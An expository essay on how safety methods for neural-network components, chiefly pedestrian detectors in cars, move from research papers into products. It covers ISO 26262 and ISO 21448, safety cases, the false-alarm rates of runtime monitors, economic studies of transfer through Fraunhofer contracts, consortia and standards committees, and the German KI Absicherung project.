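# How safety research on learned systems reaches industrial products

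## Background: what has to happen before a safety method is in a product

A learned component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. Engineers train it on a large number of labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. They don't write down what a pedestrian looks like. Manufacturers use or want to use learned components in cars, trains, aircraft and factory machines. In a large language model, almost the whole system is learned.

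Learned components fail in ways that ordinary software does not, and many researchers have studied how to catch, reduce or contain these failures. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reviews 300 papers from machine learning and safety engineering. Very few of the published methods are publicly known to be used in a product on sale. Technology transfer is the movement of knowledge or methods from those who produce them to those who use them in products. For a safety method, this means passing through an engineering discipline that is older than today's neural networks and has its own established practices.

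### Functional safety in outline

Functional safety is the discipline of keeping the risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems acceptably low. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which ISO 26262 (International Organization for Standardization, 2018) adapts for road vehicles.

Work under ISO 26262 starts from hazards, such as a car braking hard on an open motorway for no reason. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers grade each hazard by combining the probability that the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, the driver's chance of controlling it, and the severity of the likely injuries. The resulting Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest), determines how much work follows. Functions below A need only ordinary quality management. For error handling, for example, the standard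 highly recommends graceful degradation at level C, meaning that the system carries on with reduced function, and at level D it also highly recommends an independent parallel system (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*).

Engineers derive a safety goal from each hazard, then refine it into functional requirements, technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements. They check each step against the one above it on the way down and test each step on the way back up, which is why the process is usually called the V model. Somebody should then be able to trace any piece of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 software methods in the standard for this purpose, from coding guidelines and inspections to unit tests and measures of how much of the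 code the tests exercise.

Salay and Czarnecki also describe the underlying assumption that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software to an acceptable level, so nobody has to measure how often the software fails. An engineer interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that, for hardware, the standard does give guidance on acceptable faults per hour. Developers of a neural network, however, have little besides an estimated error rate.

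### Why a trained network fits badly

The V model needs a complete specification at the top, and for perception there isn't one. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People learn such categories partly from examples, and no list of rules captures them. A training set cannot replace a specification, because it is a finite sample and a specification covers every possible input. Partial specifications exist, but they leave most of the category undefined. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, a simple check can throw out some false detections.

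Reviewers also cannot check a network by reading it. Borg and colleagues mention networks with hundreds of millions of weights, for which there is no real equivalent of source code review or exhaustive coverage testing. Networks depend on their training data, which may include few dangerous situations because these are often rare. The data also becomes less representative of the world over time. Even retraining on the same data can produce a structurally different network, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

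Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki found that about 40% of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 applies to single software units do not apply to learned components. A year later, Salay and Czarnecki weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. By this weighting, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still applied to a component with readable logic but no specification. For a component with a specification but no readable logic, 97% of the testing methods still applied, but only 26% of the verification methods did. A pedestrian detector has neither a specification nor readable logic, a combination they did not score. The percentages depend on a few researchers' judgements about which methods carry over, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

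A network that overlooks a pedestrian in fog may be working exactly as built, so the failure may not count as a "malfunction". A second standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards from systems that have no faults but are not good enough for the situation. It explicitly mentions machine learning. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. A company working to ISO 21448 sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and then a validation target, such as an endurance run of a given length without hazardous behaviour. While the standard was still a draft, Salay and Czarnecki objected that it operates at the level of the vehicle and gives no requirements for developing the software. A later document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the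 trained model itself.

### The safety case

All this work has to end in something that an outsider can examine. A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that links claims, arguments and evidence. A toy version needs three boxes:

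- Claim: the car brakes in time for pedestrians on city streets, by day, at up to 50 km/h.
- Argument: the camera network detects pedestrians early enough in all conditions that occur within these limits, and a radar catches those it misses.
- Evidence: detection results on recorded drives, sorted by distance, light and clothing, plus braking tests on a track.

The limits in the claim (city streets, daylight, 50 km/h) define a small operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. A critic can challenge every step in the argument, asking for example whether the recorded drives include people in wheelchairs, or whether the radar fails in the same rain as the camera. Even a research method with good results has no obvious place in a safety case unless it answers a question of this kind.

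### Who can demand what

Carmakers develop much of their software through suppliers, and the suppliers buy data, labels and sometimes whole perception modules from other companies. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company in the Swedish car industry. The carmakers wanted documentation that traces every design decision back to the data and its labels. One interviewee said that, because of the threat of lawsuits, it is "not good enough to just believe what our supplier says".

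The supplier needs a requirement that it can build to. Instead, it may be told that the system "should never miss a single pedestrian, ever", as one developer put it, and he then has to break that down into something feasible. Carmakers press for defined quality measures, and suppliers struggle to come up with them. Suppliers can also withhold details of the development, which are their intellectual property, and a carmaker may see them only in joint reviews on site. When asked why the network in his system was a black box, a developer in the study by Heyn, Knauss and colleagues said that the supplier did not want to tell them. This matters for research because many proposed safety methods read the inner activations of the network. Language models raise the same problem. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) describes companies that may have legal duties for a model in a vehicle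 without access to its internal characteristics.

More recent interviews show no clear improvement. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) reports on 16 interviews held in 2025, again centred on Sweden. Interviewees described written requirements that no longer match what the retrained system does, and testing that lags behind the updates. Both interview samples come from one country's industry, though its companies sell and buy worldwide.

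The assessor and the regulator are outside the supply chain. An assessor is an independent body, such as a TÜV company, that examines a product or its safety case. It can ask for evidence that the safety measures exist and work, and it can withhold approval if the argument has a gap. The regulator's strongest instrument, where the law provides for it, is type approval, an authority's certification that a vehicle type meets the rules before it is sold. The regulator makes its demands of the carmaker, which then has to get the answers from its suppliers. The manufacturer can expect the assessor to give reasons and the authority to decide under published rules, but neither is responsible for finding it a better method in the research literature.

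### Five stages between a paper and a product

Somebody has to find a safety method before it can go into a product. An intermediary is an organisation that carries knowledge from research to industry, such as one of the Fraunhofer institutes for applied research in Germany. The firm receiving that knowledge needs absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, take in and use knowledge from outside. This ability depends on what the firm already knows, so a brake supplier that has never trained a neural network will get little out of a paper on uncertainty in neural networks. Economists have measured how well several of the routes from research to industry work.

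Engineers often describe progress by technology readiness levels, a scale that began at NASA and runs from 1 (someone has observed the basic principle) to 9 (the system has proved itself in operation). The scale captures how mature a technology is. It leaves out whether anybody has to use it, and for safety methods that is half the story. Five stages bring it in. Take a detector that flags camera images unlike the training data, known as an out-of-distribution detector:

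| Stage reached | What has happened | The image detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | A paper describes the method | Researchers report its false alarm rate on a public image collection |
| 2. Demonstrated with industry | A company has tried it on its own data, hardware or product | A supplier runs it on recordings from test cars |
| 3. Written into guidance or a standard | A document that companies work from names the method | A committee lists such detectors among possible measures |
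| 4. Required by a customer, assessor or law | Someone can refuse an order, a certificate or an approval without it | A carmaker's contract demands it, with a limit on false alarms |
| 5. Used in a product on sale | Customers get it | It runs in cars on the road |

The stages do not have to happen in order. A company can take a method from a paper straight into its product without telling a standards committee. Stage 3 also does not automatically lead to stage 5. The method tables in ISO 26262 grade techniques from "highly recommended" down to no recommendation at all, so a company can use a method other than the one listed. According to ISO, the draft third edition also exempts systems already released for production, or under development, when it is published. New editions take years to produce. The second dates from 2018, and according to ISO's records, the first part of the third had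 only reached the end of a comment period on its working draft in March 2026.

The two outcomes also differ in how visible they are. Anyone can buy ISO 21448 from ISO for 227 Swiss francs and read it, but nobody outside the company can inspect a car's software that way. A method may therefore be in use somewhere even if no public evidence puts it at stage 5.

### What stands between the detector and the car

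Suppose the paper at stage 1 reports that the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary images. That may be tolerable on a benchmark, but a camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a 5% rate means 5,400 false alarms an hour. A 0.1% rate still means 108 an hour, or nearly two a minute. To get one false alarm an hour, the rate would have to fall to one in 108,000 ordinary images, or about 0.0009%. The rarer unfamiliar images are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches all of them, a 5% rate produces about 500 false alarms for each real one.

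The 5,400 alarms are counted per image, and they come in clumps because neighbouring images look alike. A team can also wait for several flagged images in a row before it reacts, though this adds some delay. A better measure is the number of separate false alarms per hour of driving. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, counted separate false alarms for a related monitor, which predicts whether a car's planned path will lead to a collision. With one false alarm every two minutes, it caught between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the driving system. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. They add that their 50 minutes of test driving is too short to measure a rate of one an hour, which would matter for deployment.

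If false alarms occur independently at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which drops to 5% when T is about 3/r. Fifty minutes without a false alarm would therefore support only a claim that the rate is below 3.6 per hour. To support a claim of less than one false alarm per thousand hours, a team needs about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

Other recent monitors are no closer. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes one that warns when a laser-scanner network has missed an object. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also raises an alarm on 76% of the frames without one. A false-alarm rate measured in the laboratory also may not hold elsewhere. *RESCUE* (2026) reports that a monitor tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate produced 26.5% in tests on robot control models. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026),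 which keeps learning after deployment, raised false alarms on 8% to 9% of successful runs in most simulated tests, but on 19% to 37% under compound drift, where failures occur close together.

A better false alarm rate would still leave the product team with a list of other needs:

- Computing budget. At 30 images a second everything has to fit into 33 milliseconds, next to the perception network itself. "You don't have that much compute power in the car", one of the engineers told Heyn, Knauss and colleagues. Here research has good news. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* needs about 2 milliseconds per call on one core of a small embedded computer.
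- A safe reaction. The car has to do something when the alarm comes: slow down, hand over to the driver, or stop. In simulated scenarios built to be dangerous, Xiong and colleagues had the car brake to a standstill at each alarm, and collisions fell from 63.9% of runs to 23.7%. On an ordinary motorway the same reaction to a false alarm is unprovoked braking, which is itself a hazard under ISO 21448. A milder reaction, such as ignoring the camera for a moment, costs availability, as *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) points out.
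- Evidence that an assessor accepts. This is probably the hardest item.

Safety engineers have an accepted pattern for putting a monitor around a component they cannot verify. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a network that estimates the charge of a car battery. A simple monitor with no learning in it watches voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. Engineers can develop the monitor by the ordinary rules and give it the strict integrity level. The pattern relieves the network of safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene for every way the network can fail.

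The image detector does not meet that condition. It has no equivalent of a thermometer, and it is usually a statistical or learned component itself, so the assessor's questions about specification, readability and data apply to it too. It also measures how unfamiliar an image is, not how dangerous. Xiong and colleagues, drawing on a survey of such monitors, note that unfamiliar images can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. The safety case must therefore also argue that the network is likely to be wrong about unusual images, with evidence from the roads where the car will drive. The paper at stage 1 did not have to supply that evidence, and the recordings that could provide it mostly belong to carmakers and their suppliers.

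## What studies have measured about the routes from research to industry

Economists cannot directly observe a safety method moving from a laboratory into a car, so they count traces of the transfer, such as research contracts, patents, citations, committee seats and sales. Most of their work concerns technology in general, and none of the studies below measures whether a product became safer. They are still the best evidence on which routes bring any research into industry and how long that takes.

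### Contracts with an applied research institute

The best data on intermediaries concern Germany's Fraunhofer Society. According to the European Patent Office, it has about 32,000 staff at 76 locations and an annual research budget of €3.4 billion. Private firms fund part of that budget, typically by hiring Fraunhofer scientists to solve a technical problem.

For *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (2019), Comin, Licht and colleagues merged Fraunhofer's confidential contract records with the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which tracks the performance and innovation activities of a large panel of firms. The contracts date from 1997 to 2014, according to their summary for the economics site VoxEU.

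Firms that sign research contracts are not a random sample. A growing firm has money to spend and probably ambitious managers, so it would outperform other firms even if the Fraunhofer scientists contributed nothing. Economists usually address this with an "instrument", a variable that affects firms' contract spending but has no other connection to their growth. Comin and colleagues constructed one from the data using the economist Arthur Lewbel's 2012 method. Roughly, they predict each firm's contract spending from its other characteristics and keep the part they cannot predict. If that remainder varies more among large firms than small ones, say, they can combine it with firm size to get a variable that moves with contract spending but not with managers' ambition. This works only if ambition links contracts and growth equally strongly in large and small firms, which is hard to verify.

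A study of Fraunhofer contracts estimates that they raise a firm's sales by up to 18% and its productivity by up to 12% over 15 years. That is about 1.1% a year for sales and 0.8% for productivity, which seems plausible. The short-run estimate, that contracts 1% larger raise sales growth by 1.3 percentage points, is harder to believe. If taken literally, it means that a firm that spent 10% more on Fraunhofer contracts would grow 13 percentage points faster.

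The effects of contracts with Fraunhofer are stronger for firms that work with it more often, and when the contract aims to generate new technology rather than implement existing technology. According to the economists' VoxEU summary, contracts also raise the share of sales from new products and the share of employees with a university-level education. These findings fit the idea of absorptive capacity, since a firm that develops technology with scientists also learns how to use later technology. They are less encouraging for a supplier that wants an institute to install a monitor from a published paper, because contracts to implement existing technology have smaller effects.

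Torben Schubert, who co-wrote the paper, also worked for the organisation under study. The first version, by Comin, Licht and colleagues (2018) under the same title, lists his affiliations as a research centre at Lund University and Fraunhofer ISI, the society's own institute for innovation research. The contract data are also confidential, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis. A check with other data would be very valuable, although neither fact makes the result wrong.

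*The effect of applied research institutes on invention* (Llanos Paredes, 2023) measures how five Fraunhofer centres opened in the 2000s affected patenting nearby. It follows 65,963 European patent applicants, both firms and independent inventors, from 1980 to 2019. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that here compares the change in patenting near a new centre with the change elsewhere over the same years. Applicants near a new centre filed at least 13% more patents than they otherwise would have. Because Fraunhofer may choose cities that are already growing, Llanos Paredes also compared these cities with others that got their own centre by the end of the 2010s, and the effect remained. The increase came from applicants becoming more productive, not from inventors clustering around the centre.

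The two studies use different data, outcomes and ways of handling selection, and both find a benefit. So it is fairly safe to say that applied institutes get knowledge into firms, though the exact percentages are less certain.

### Consortia of firms

In a research consortium, such as the German project KI Absicherung on the safety of pedestrian detection, several companies work on a problem together, often with public money. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) is the most thorough statistical study of consortia. It covers government-sponsored consortia that Japanese companies formed between 1980 and 1992. Branstetter and Sakakibara listed as many of these as they could find and had usable company data for about 145 of them. Officials at the Japanese patent office matched each consortium's goals to patent classes. Branstetter and Sakakibara then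 counted the members' patents in the target field before, during and after the project, and compared them with those of similar firms that had not joined.

After removing all the fixed differences between firms and projects, Branstetter and Sakakibara found that consortium members gained around 5% in patenting, counted in US patents. The gain is statistically significant and lasts. Their simpler estimates are much larger. In the year a consortium started, its members filed about 63% more patents in the field than the comparison firms, even after allowing for earlier patenting and research budgets. A consortium can hardly cause a lead of that size in its first year, so much of it probably reflects which firms join.

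The consortium members' lead shrank to about 14% by the eighth year and then grew again. Half of the consortia ended between four and eight years after they began. Many consortia owned the patents from their joint research, so a firm with a good idea had a reason to hold it back until the project was over. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms did this, though firms may also have needed those years to work the results into their own research. Firms also told them in interviews that, when a technology looked commercially promising, they often ran a parallel programme in-house, which would not appear in the consortium's final report.

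Some consortia did better than others, and Branstetter and Sakakibara tested two explanations from economic theory. One is that firms learn more from partners who work on similar technology. To measure similarity, they listed each firm's patents by field and calculated

T = (F₁ · F₂) / (|F₁| |F₂|),

where F₁ and F₂ are the two firms' lists. Take a firm with 30 patents in image sensors and 40 in brakes, and a partner with 40 and 30. Then T is (1,200 + 1,200) / (50 × 50) = 0.96. If the partner has patents only in textiles, T is 0. The average across the consortia was 0.47.

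The other explanation is that partners who sell the same products have less reason to contribute, because competition takes away their gains from the research. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured this rivalry by how often two firms competed in 591 narrowly defined product markets.

They then compared the same firm's results across different consortia. They estimated that a consortium one standard deviation closer in technology brought a firm about 14% more US patents, and that one with one standard deviation more market overlap brought about 8% fewer. The technology result held up in the strictest tests, but the market overlap result did not. In a smaller sample, the estimate for market overlap changed sign, though it was then statistically indistinguishable from zero.

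For that smaller sample, Branstetter and Sakakibara also had a survey of the companies' research managers. Consortia that did more basic research did clearly better, with about a third more patents for each standard deviation increase in basic research. Central management made no measurable difference, and the size of the budget made none in several of the estimates. They conclude that a consortium's design matters more than its budget. They admit that errors in the spending data could produce the same result, which seems quite possible because they had to assume that all members of a consortium spent equal amounts.

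Carmakers would meet only some of these criteria. They work on similar technology, which helps, and research on the safety of neural networks is still fairly basic, which should also help. But they sell to the same customers, which is probably a disadvantage. None of this evidence covers the whole path from a consortium's results to a product.

### What patents and sales leave out

A patent does not show that anyone uses an idea, and most useful knowledge leaves universities in other ways. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (Kotti, Gousios and Spinellis, 2022) cites a study by Agrawal and Henderson of two engineering departments at MIT, where most professors never patented anything and patents accounted for less than 10% of the knowledge that went to industry.

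Kotti and her co-authors looked for software engineering patents that cite research papers. They found 4,354, which cite 1,690 papers from four leading journals and conferences, or about 15% of the 11,419 papers they had collected from these venues. This share probably underestimates the papers' influence, because engineers can use a paper without patenting anything. It may also overestimate it, since a patent can cite a paper that contributed little to the invention.

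A paper's citation count is a poor guide to its practical value. Kotti and colleagues describe a survey in which 512 Microsoft practitioners rated 571 software engineering papers. They called the work essential or worthwhile in 71% of the ratings, but the ratings did not correlate with the papers' citations. In another study, interviewers asked practitioners at ten companies about research on software teams spread across several countries. The practitioners thought the topic useful, but none had consulted the literature. They relied on books, blogs, forums and their own experience.

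The benefits of safety research are harder to measure. If a better camera network lets a carmaker offer a new function, the benefit shows up in sales, but a collision that a monitor prevents leaves nothing to count. The monitor may well also have made the car more expensive and its braking more hesitant. A company could also keep a good safety method secret, or give it away so that its competitors don't cause an accident that discredits them all, and neither choice would produce a patent. The Fraunhofer and consortium studies therefore support only the claim that these organisations transfer knowledge that firms find profitable. Firms may not adopt a safety method unless someone outside asks for it, for example through a standard.

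### Standards committees

Once a committee has put a method into a standard, companies that never read research papers come across it anyway. Knut Blind, an economist at Fraunhofer ISI, has studied this route for some two decades with various co-authors. (As with the contract study, a Fraunhofer employee is measuring a kind of transfer in which Fraunhofer takes part.)

Blind and Gauch (2009), in *Research and standardisation in nanotechnology*, treat standardisation as a channel that runs alongside research from basic science to the market, with different kinds of standard useful at different points. Terminology standards are useful early, because researchers cannot compare results if they use the same word for different things. Measurement and testing standards help once people want to apply the science and need to check each other's claims. Interface standards let products from different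 makers work together. Quality, health and safety standards matter most when a product is close to sale.

Three kinds of standard could apply to the image detector from the background section. A terminology standard would define what counts as an unfamiliar image. A measurement standard would specify how to count false alarms per hour of driving. A safety standard might limit those false alarms or recommend that cars have such a detector. Research would enter a standard in all three cases, but only the safety standard would give a manufacturer a direct reason to install the detector.

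Blind and Gauch tried out their model in a survey of people involved in German nanotechnology research. Germany led Europe in this field and was second only to the United States worldwide. Yet it had not gained a leading position in standardisation, which suggests that a strong research base doesn't lead to standards by itself.

Standards are one route from research to industry, but few researchers help write them. Blind and Gauch (2007), in *Why researchers aren't standardizing*, describe an EU project that asked more than 500 researchers about this between 2004 and 2006. Later studies examined one organisation, the Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM) in Germany. Zi and Blind (2015), in *Researchers' participation in standardisation*, used the publication, patent and committee records of more than 600 of its researchers. Those who published more high-quality scientific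 work were less likely to sit on standards committees, while those who wrote more technical, industry-oriented publications were more likely to. Researchers with higher academic qualifications also did more committee work.

These correlations could come from limited time, from taste or from the way the institute rewards people. Blind, Pohlisch and Zi (2018), in *Publishing, patenting, and standardization*, asked 129 BAM researchers about their motives. The researchers published because everybody did, patented because they wanted to commercialise something, and worked on standards mainly because they found it worthwhile in itself. The barriers they described lay mostly in the activity or in the system around it. Standards work is a weak basis for a transfer channel if it depends on volunteers whose employers judge them on other work. Testing materials is BAM's core business, so a university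 machine learning group, whose members compete for places at a few conferences, probably has even less reason to send someone to a standards committee for several years, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Members of standards committees view research more favourably. For their study of standards, *The role of research and other inputs for the development and impacts*, Blind and Kromer (2025) surveyed more than 30,000 experts active in DIN, the German standards body. Almost 3,000 replied, mostly from industry. They named their own and collaborative research among the most relevant sources for new standards, along with policy initiatives (including regulation) and customer requirements. They considered research most important for measurement and testing standards, followed closely by quality and environmental standards. Because about nine in ten experts did not reply, the results may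 overrepresent those who care about research. The answers still agree with the 2009 model, in which measurement is one of the first things that research can contribute.

Researchers and standards committees also have to meet at the right time. IMC Krems (2022), an Austrian university, summarises a study for the European Commission by Jelena Angelis and Alfred Radauer, who examined standardisation in EU-funded research projects. They found that research consortia need close links to the technical committees, and that researchers in the less successful projects often knew little about how standardisation works. Even a well-informed project can miss a revision, because publicly funded projects commonly last three or four years, much less than the gap between editions of ISO 26262. A project that finishes soon after a new edition has to find someone to maintain its results until the next one,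 after the funding has ended and the doctoral students have left.

### How long it takes

The usual estimate for software comes from Redwine and Riddle (1985), in *Software Technology Maturation*. They compiled histories of some fifteen technologies, including structured programming, formal verification and the operating system Unix, and dated when each one entered six phases: basic research, formulation of the concept, development, use by the developers, use by outsiders, and popularisation. According to the summary in Pfleeger (1998), *Making change*, an idea took between 11 and 23 years to reach the point where it could spread through the technical community, with a mean of 17. Of those 17 years, 7.5 came after the technology had been developed.

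The sample is small and probably makes the process look better than it is. According to Locklear's (2019) retelling in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, only six of the technologies had reached the last phase by 1985. The slow ones were still in earlier phases, and the histories barely cover ideas that failed. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program and was the technology most obviously relevant to safety, had not reached the last phase. Redwine and Riddle thought they had too few cases to predict how long any particular technology would take.

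The studies found that technologies tended to fail without certain conditions, including a clearly recognised need, good earlier experiences that people could point to, committed managers, and training with plenty of examples. Some contracts slowed a technology down, while others sped it up by requiring its use.

Later researchers have often repeated the estimate but seldom tested it. Locklear assessed 76 publications that cite it. Of these, 63 agreed with it and 12 disagreed, but their agreement isn't evidence that the estimate is correct. Ten publications applied the six phases to other fields, several just by sorting papers into phases. One of the more informative, on software architecture for robots, shows about 20 years of development.

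The Impact Project, a volunteer effort under the Association for Computing Machinery, comes closer to a real test. Its members started from successful commercial products and traced the ideas in them back through standards, prototypes, papers and theses. Wolf's *Does Software Engineering Research have Impact on Software Engineering Practice?* reports the results for middleware, the software that lets programs on different computers work together. Ideas took 15 to 20 years to go from first publication to wide availability in products. This agrees with Redwine and Riddle but has the same bias, because starting from successful products leaves out the failures.

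The lag is shorter when measured to an earlier step, a patent that cites the research. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) examined patents that cite papers on human-computer interaction and found that the papers were 10.5 years old on average. The median lag rose from around 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. Part of that increase may be because an older field has more old papers to cite.

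Neural networks have moved from research to industry faster than any of these figures suggest. Borg and colleagues noted in 2018 that convolutional networks had needed only about five years of steady research to match people at classifying images, and that chip companies were already selling hardware for running them in cars. If safety methods need the usual 15 to 20 years, products will contain learned components long before they contain most of the methods for making those components safe. A method can also become outdated before it reaches products. The engineers whom Saeeda and Abraham interviewed in 2025 described a move to end-to-end transformer designs, where one large network does the work of several separate modules. A monitor that checks the output of one of those modules may not work with such a design, because the network may not produce that output.

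### People, and rules from outside

The Impact Project also looked at how ideas had travelled. According to Wolf, they travelled most successfully when people changed jobs. Bruce Nelson, for example, developed remote procedure calls, which let one computer run a routine on another, in his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. He then moved to the company laboratory Xerox PARC, where he co-wrote the definitive paper on them. Jim Waldo helped to write an industry standard for distributed software at Hewlett-Packard and later wrote the specification of a related technology at Sun. Nearly all the traces led back to a doctoral thesis. Standards were also critical, because ideas did not spread without broad agreement on them.

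Vendors and researchers disagreed about who deserved the credit. Vendors tended to credit research with algorithms and reusable code, but regarded the concepts as common sense. Researchers thought the concept was the contribution and that making it fast and reliable was common sense. This is a good reason to be careful with any account of transfer from only one side.

Companies can also send people to conferences to learn about research. Baruffaldi and Poege (2025), in *Like Stars*, studied what firms learn at computer science conferences, where most machine learning research appears. Firms that participate more may simply be better at research, so the researchers used direct flights as an instrument. A direct flight makes a given scientist more likely to attend, and it has nothing to do with the firm. Baruffaldi and Poege found that firms learn from the scientists they meet this way, but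 only if they participate intensely, for instance by presenting papers or sponsoring the event.

Pfleeger reports similar experiences from Marvin Zelkowitz, a software researcher who studied NASA. Personal contact was essential for change, but NASA rarely relied on it, and its most successful transfers took place outside the official transfer programme. Zelkowitz also described a route in which an outside organisation imposes the technology by rule, even if the recipients are not enthusiastic. In Pfleeger's scheme, this route finally reaches the laggards, who change only when they are certain that a technology will work or when someone forces them. One of her examples of accelerated adoption is the use of formal methods by the UK Ministry of Defence, a customer that can write its own requirements.

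### What engineers who build learned components report

The studies so far cover technology in general, mostly in an earlier period. Interviews with people who build perception systems are closer to the subject, though the samples are small.

In 2018, the obstacles were mainly conceptual. Borg and colleagues reported on SMILE, a Swedish project involving the research institute RISE, Volvo's car and truck companies and two engineering firms. The team held monthly workshops with industry experts while reviewing the academic literature, and used the results of each to inform the other. Research on the safety of neural networks in cars was so new that the team widened its search to other kinds of machine learning and other autonomous machines. The experts confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). The project recommended borrowing methods from aerospace,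 testing in simulation, and putting monitors, or "safety cages", around the networks. By 2018, then, engineers at large manufacturers had seen the research and had a fair idea which methods they wanted, so lack of awareness can't fully explain what happened afterwards, at least in Sweden.

By 2025, engineers were complaining more about change. Saeeda and Abraham interviewed engineers from Volvo, Polestar, Scania and the supplier Aptiv, among others. They call the backlog of outdated requirements and postponed tests "requirements debt", and it also builds up when the hardware changes. A new camera or laser scanner alters the data that the network receives, so engineers have to recalibrate the software that combines the sensors' data. If they postpone this, the whole system becomes less reliable.

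The target moves from outside as well. One engineering manager said that Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, used to be the only such set of tests, and that now "these tests are being fine-tuned for each and every country". A software engineer pointed out that even the risk analysis gives different scores as the tools and methods change, so the team has to adapt its testing. For someone with a new safety method, this means that one successful demonstration isn't worth much for long. The manufacturer may have replaced both the network and its sensors by the time the assessor reads the results. A method that a team can rerun cheaply after every update has a much better chance than one that needs a specialist for three months. (Saeeda and Abraham did not test this, but it follows fairly directly from what their interviewees describe.)

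Researchers and engineers also want different evidence. In a study by Zelkowitz, Wallace and Binkley that Pfleeger cites, practitioners valued case studies, field studies and repeated controlled experiments, from which they could learn about their own environment. Researchers preferred theoretical proof, static analysis (checking a program without running it) and simulation. Pfleeger lists experiments in toy situations among the things that hold a technology back, and a brake engineer is likely to see a result on a public image collection as that kind of experiment.

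Some methods deliver too little to justify their costs. Kotti and colleagues surveyed researchers who had written prize-winning and highly cited software engineering papers, and about a quarter replied. When their work had not spread, they mostly blamed a lack of funding or an unfavourable balance of costs and benefits. The second reason is notable because inventors have every motive to blame someone else.

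### Four predictions

If these findings carry over to the safety of learned components, the cases should show the following.

1. Methods get beyond a demonstration mostly where people worked on both sides, by changing jobs, sitting on the committee or building the system together. A manufacturer that took a method from a paper without ever dealing with its inventors would be a counterexample.
2. Consortia of competing firms get as far as stage 2, a demonstration with industry, and then go quiet in public while the members continue on their own. A jointly developed method that turns up by name in the safety case of a product on sale would count against this.
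3. Standards take up researchers' terms and ways of measuring before they require any particular method, and the people who bring them in come from companies and applied institutes more often than from the groups with the best publication records.
4. By the end of 2026, methods have reached stage 5, a product on sale, only where a customer, assessor or authority demanded them or where the company that developed them also sells the product. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki published their analysis of ISO 26262 in 2017. Counting from there, a method as fast as the fastest of Redwine and Riddle's technologies would be ready to spread in 2028, and an average one in 2034. If ordinary suppliers are already shipping published safety methods that nobody made them use, the old estimates are too slow for this field.

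## A German car industry consortium: KI Absicherung

KI Absicherung ("AI assurance") was a German research project on how to argue that a neural network for detecting pedestrians is safe enough to use in an automated car. It ran from July 2019 to June 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, it had 24 partners and a budget of €41 million, of which the German economics ministry paid €19.2 million. Volkswagen led the consortium. Audi, BMW and Opel took part, as did the suppliers Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF, several software companies and eight research organisations.

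Two of the research partners were Fraunhofer institutes. Fraunhofer IAIS, which works on data analysis and AI, was deputy leader and coordinated the science. Fraunhofer IKS, which works on safe software systems, joined the subproject responsible for combining all the partners' results into one safety argument. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*, the institute also led the planning of how to evaluate the safety requirements. These intermediaries therefore helped coordinate and combine the partners' work, while the companies built most of the networks and data.

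The most detailed public account is *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), a 169-page report by the supplier Valeo on what its German sensor company did in all five subprojects. It naturally gives Valeo a large part in most of the events, but it is frank about what failed.

### Why competitors shared the work

Companies that sell competing driver assistance systems have good reasons to keep their research to themselves, but cost is one reason to share it. Nagel writes that the partners could have handled many of the topics at this scale only by working together, because they needed common data and shared subcontractors. Public money also covered 47% of the budget.

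The other reason is approval. Nagel expects that future vehicles are unlikely to get an operating permit unless somebody can assure the safety of their AI functions. A company that invents its own way of arguing that its AI is safe has to persuade the assessor alone, and the assessor has nothing to compare the argument with. If the whole industry argues in the same way, no company gains a lead, but each is less likely to build a product that nobody will approve. Suppliers also find out early what their customers, the carmakers, will ask for.

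Because the partners still had secrets to protect, their contract set several levels of confidentiality, and they decided who would receive each bundle of results. They hoped that other consortia would copy this arrangement. In total they defined 147 results, of which 31 were software, 11 were trained networks and 81 were documents, such as specifications, evaluations and guidelines.

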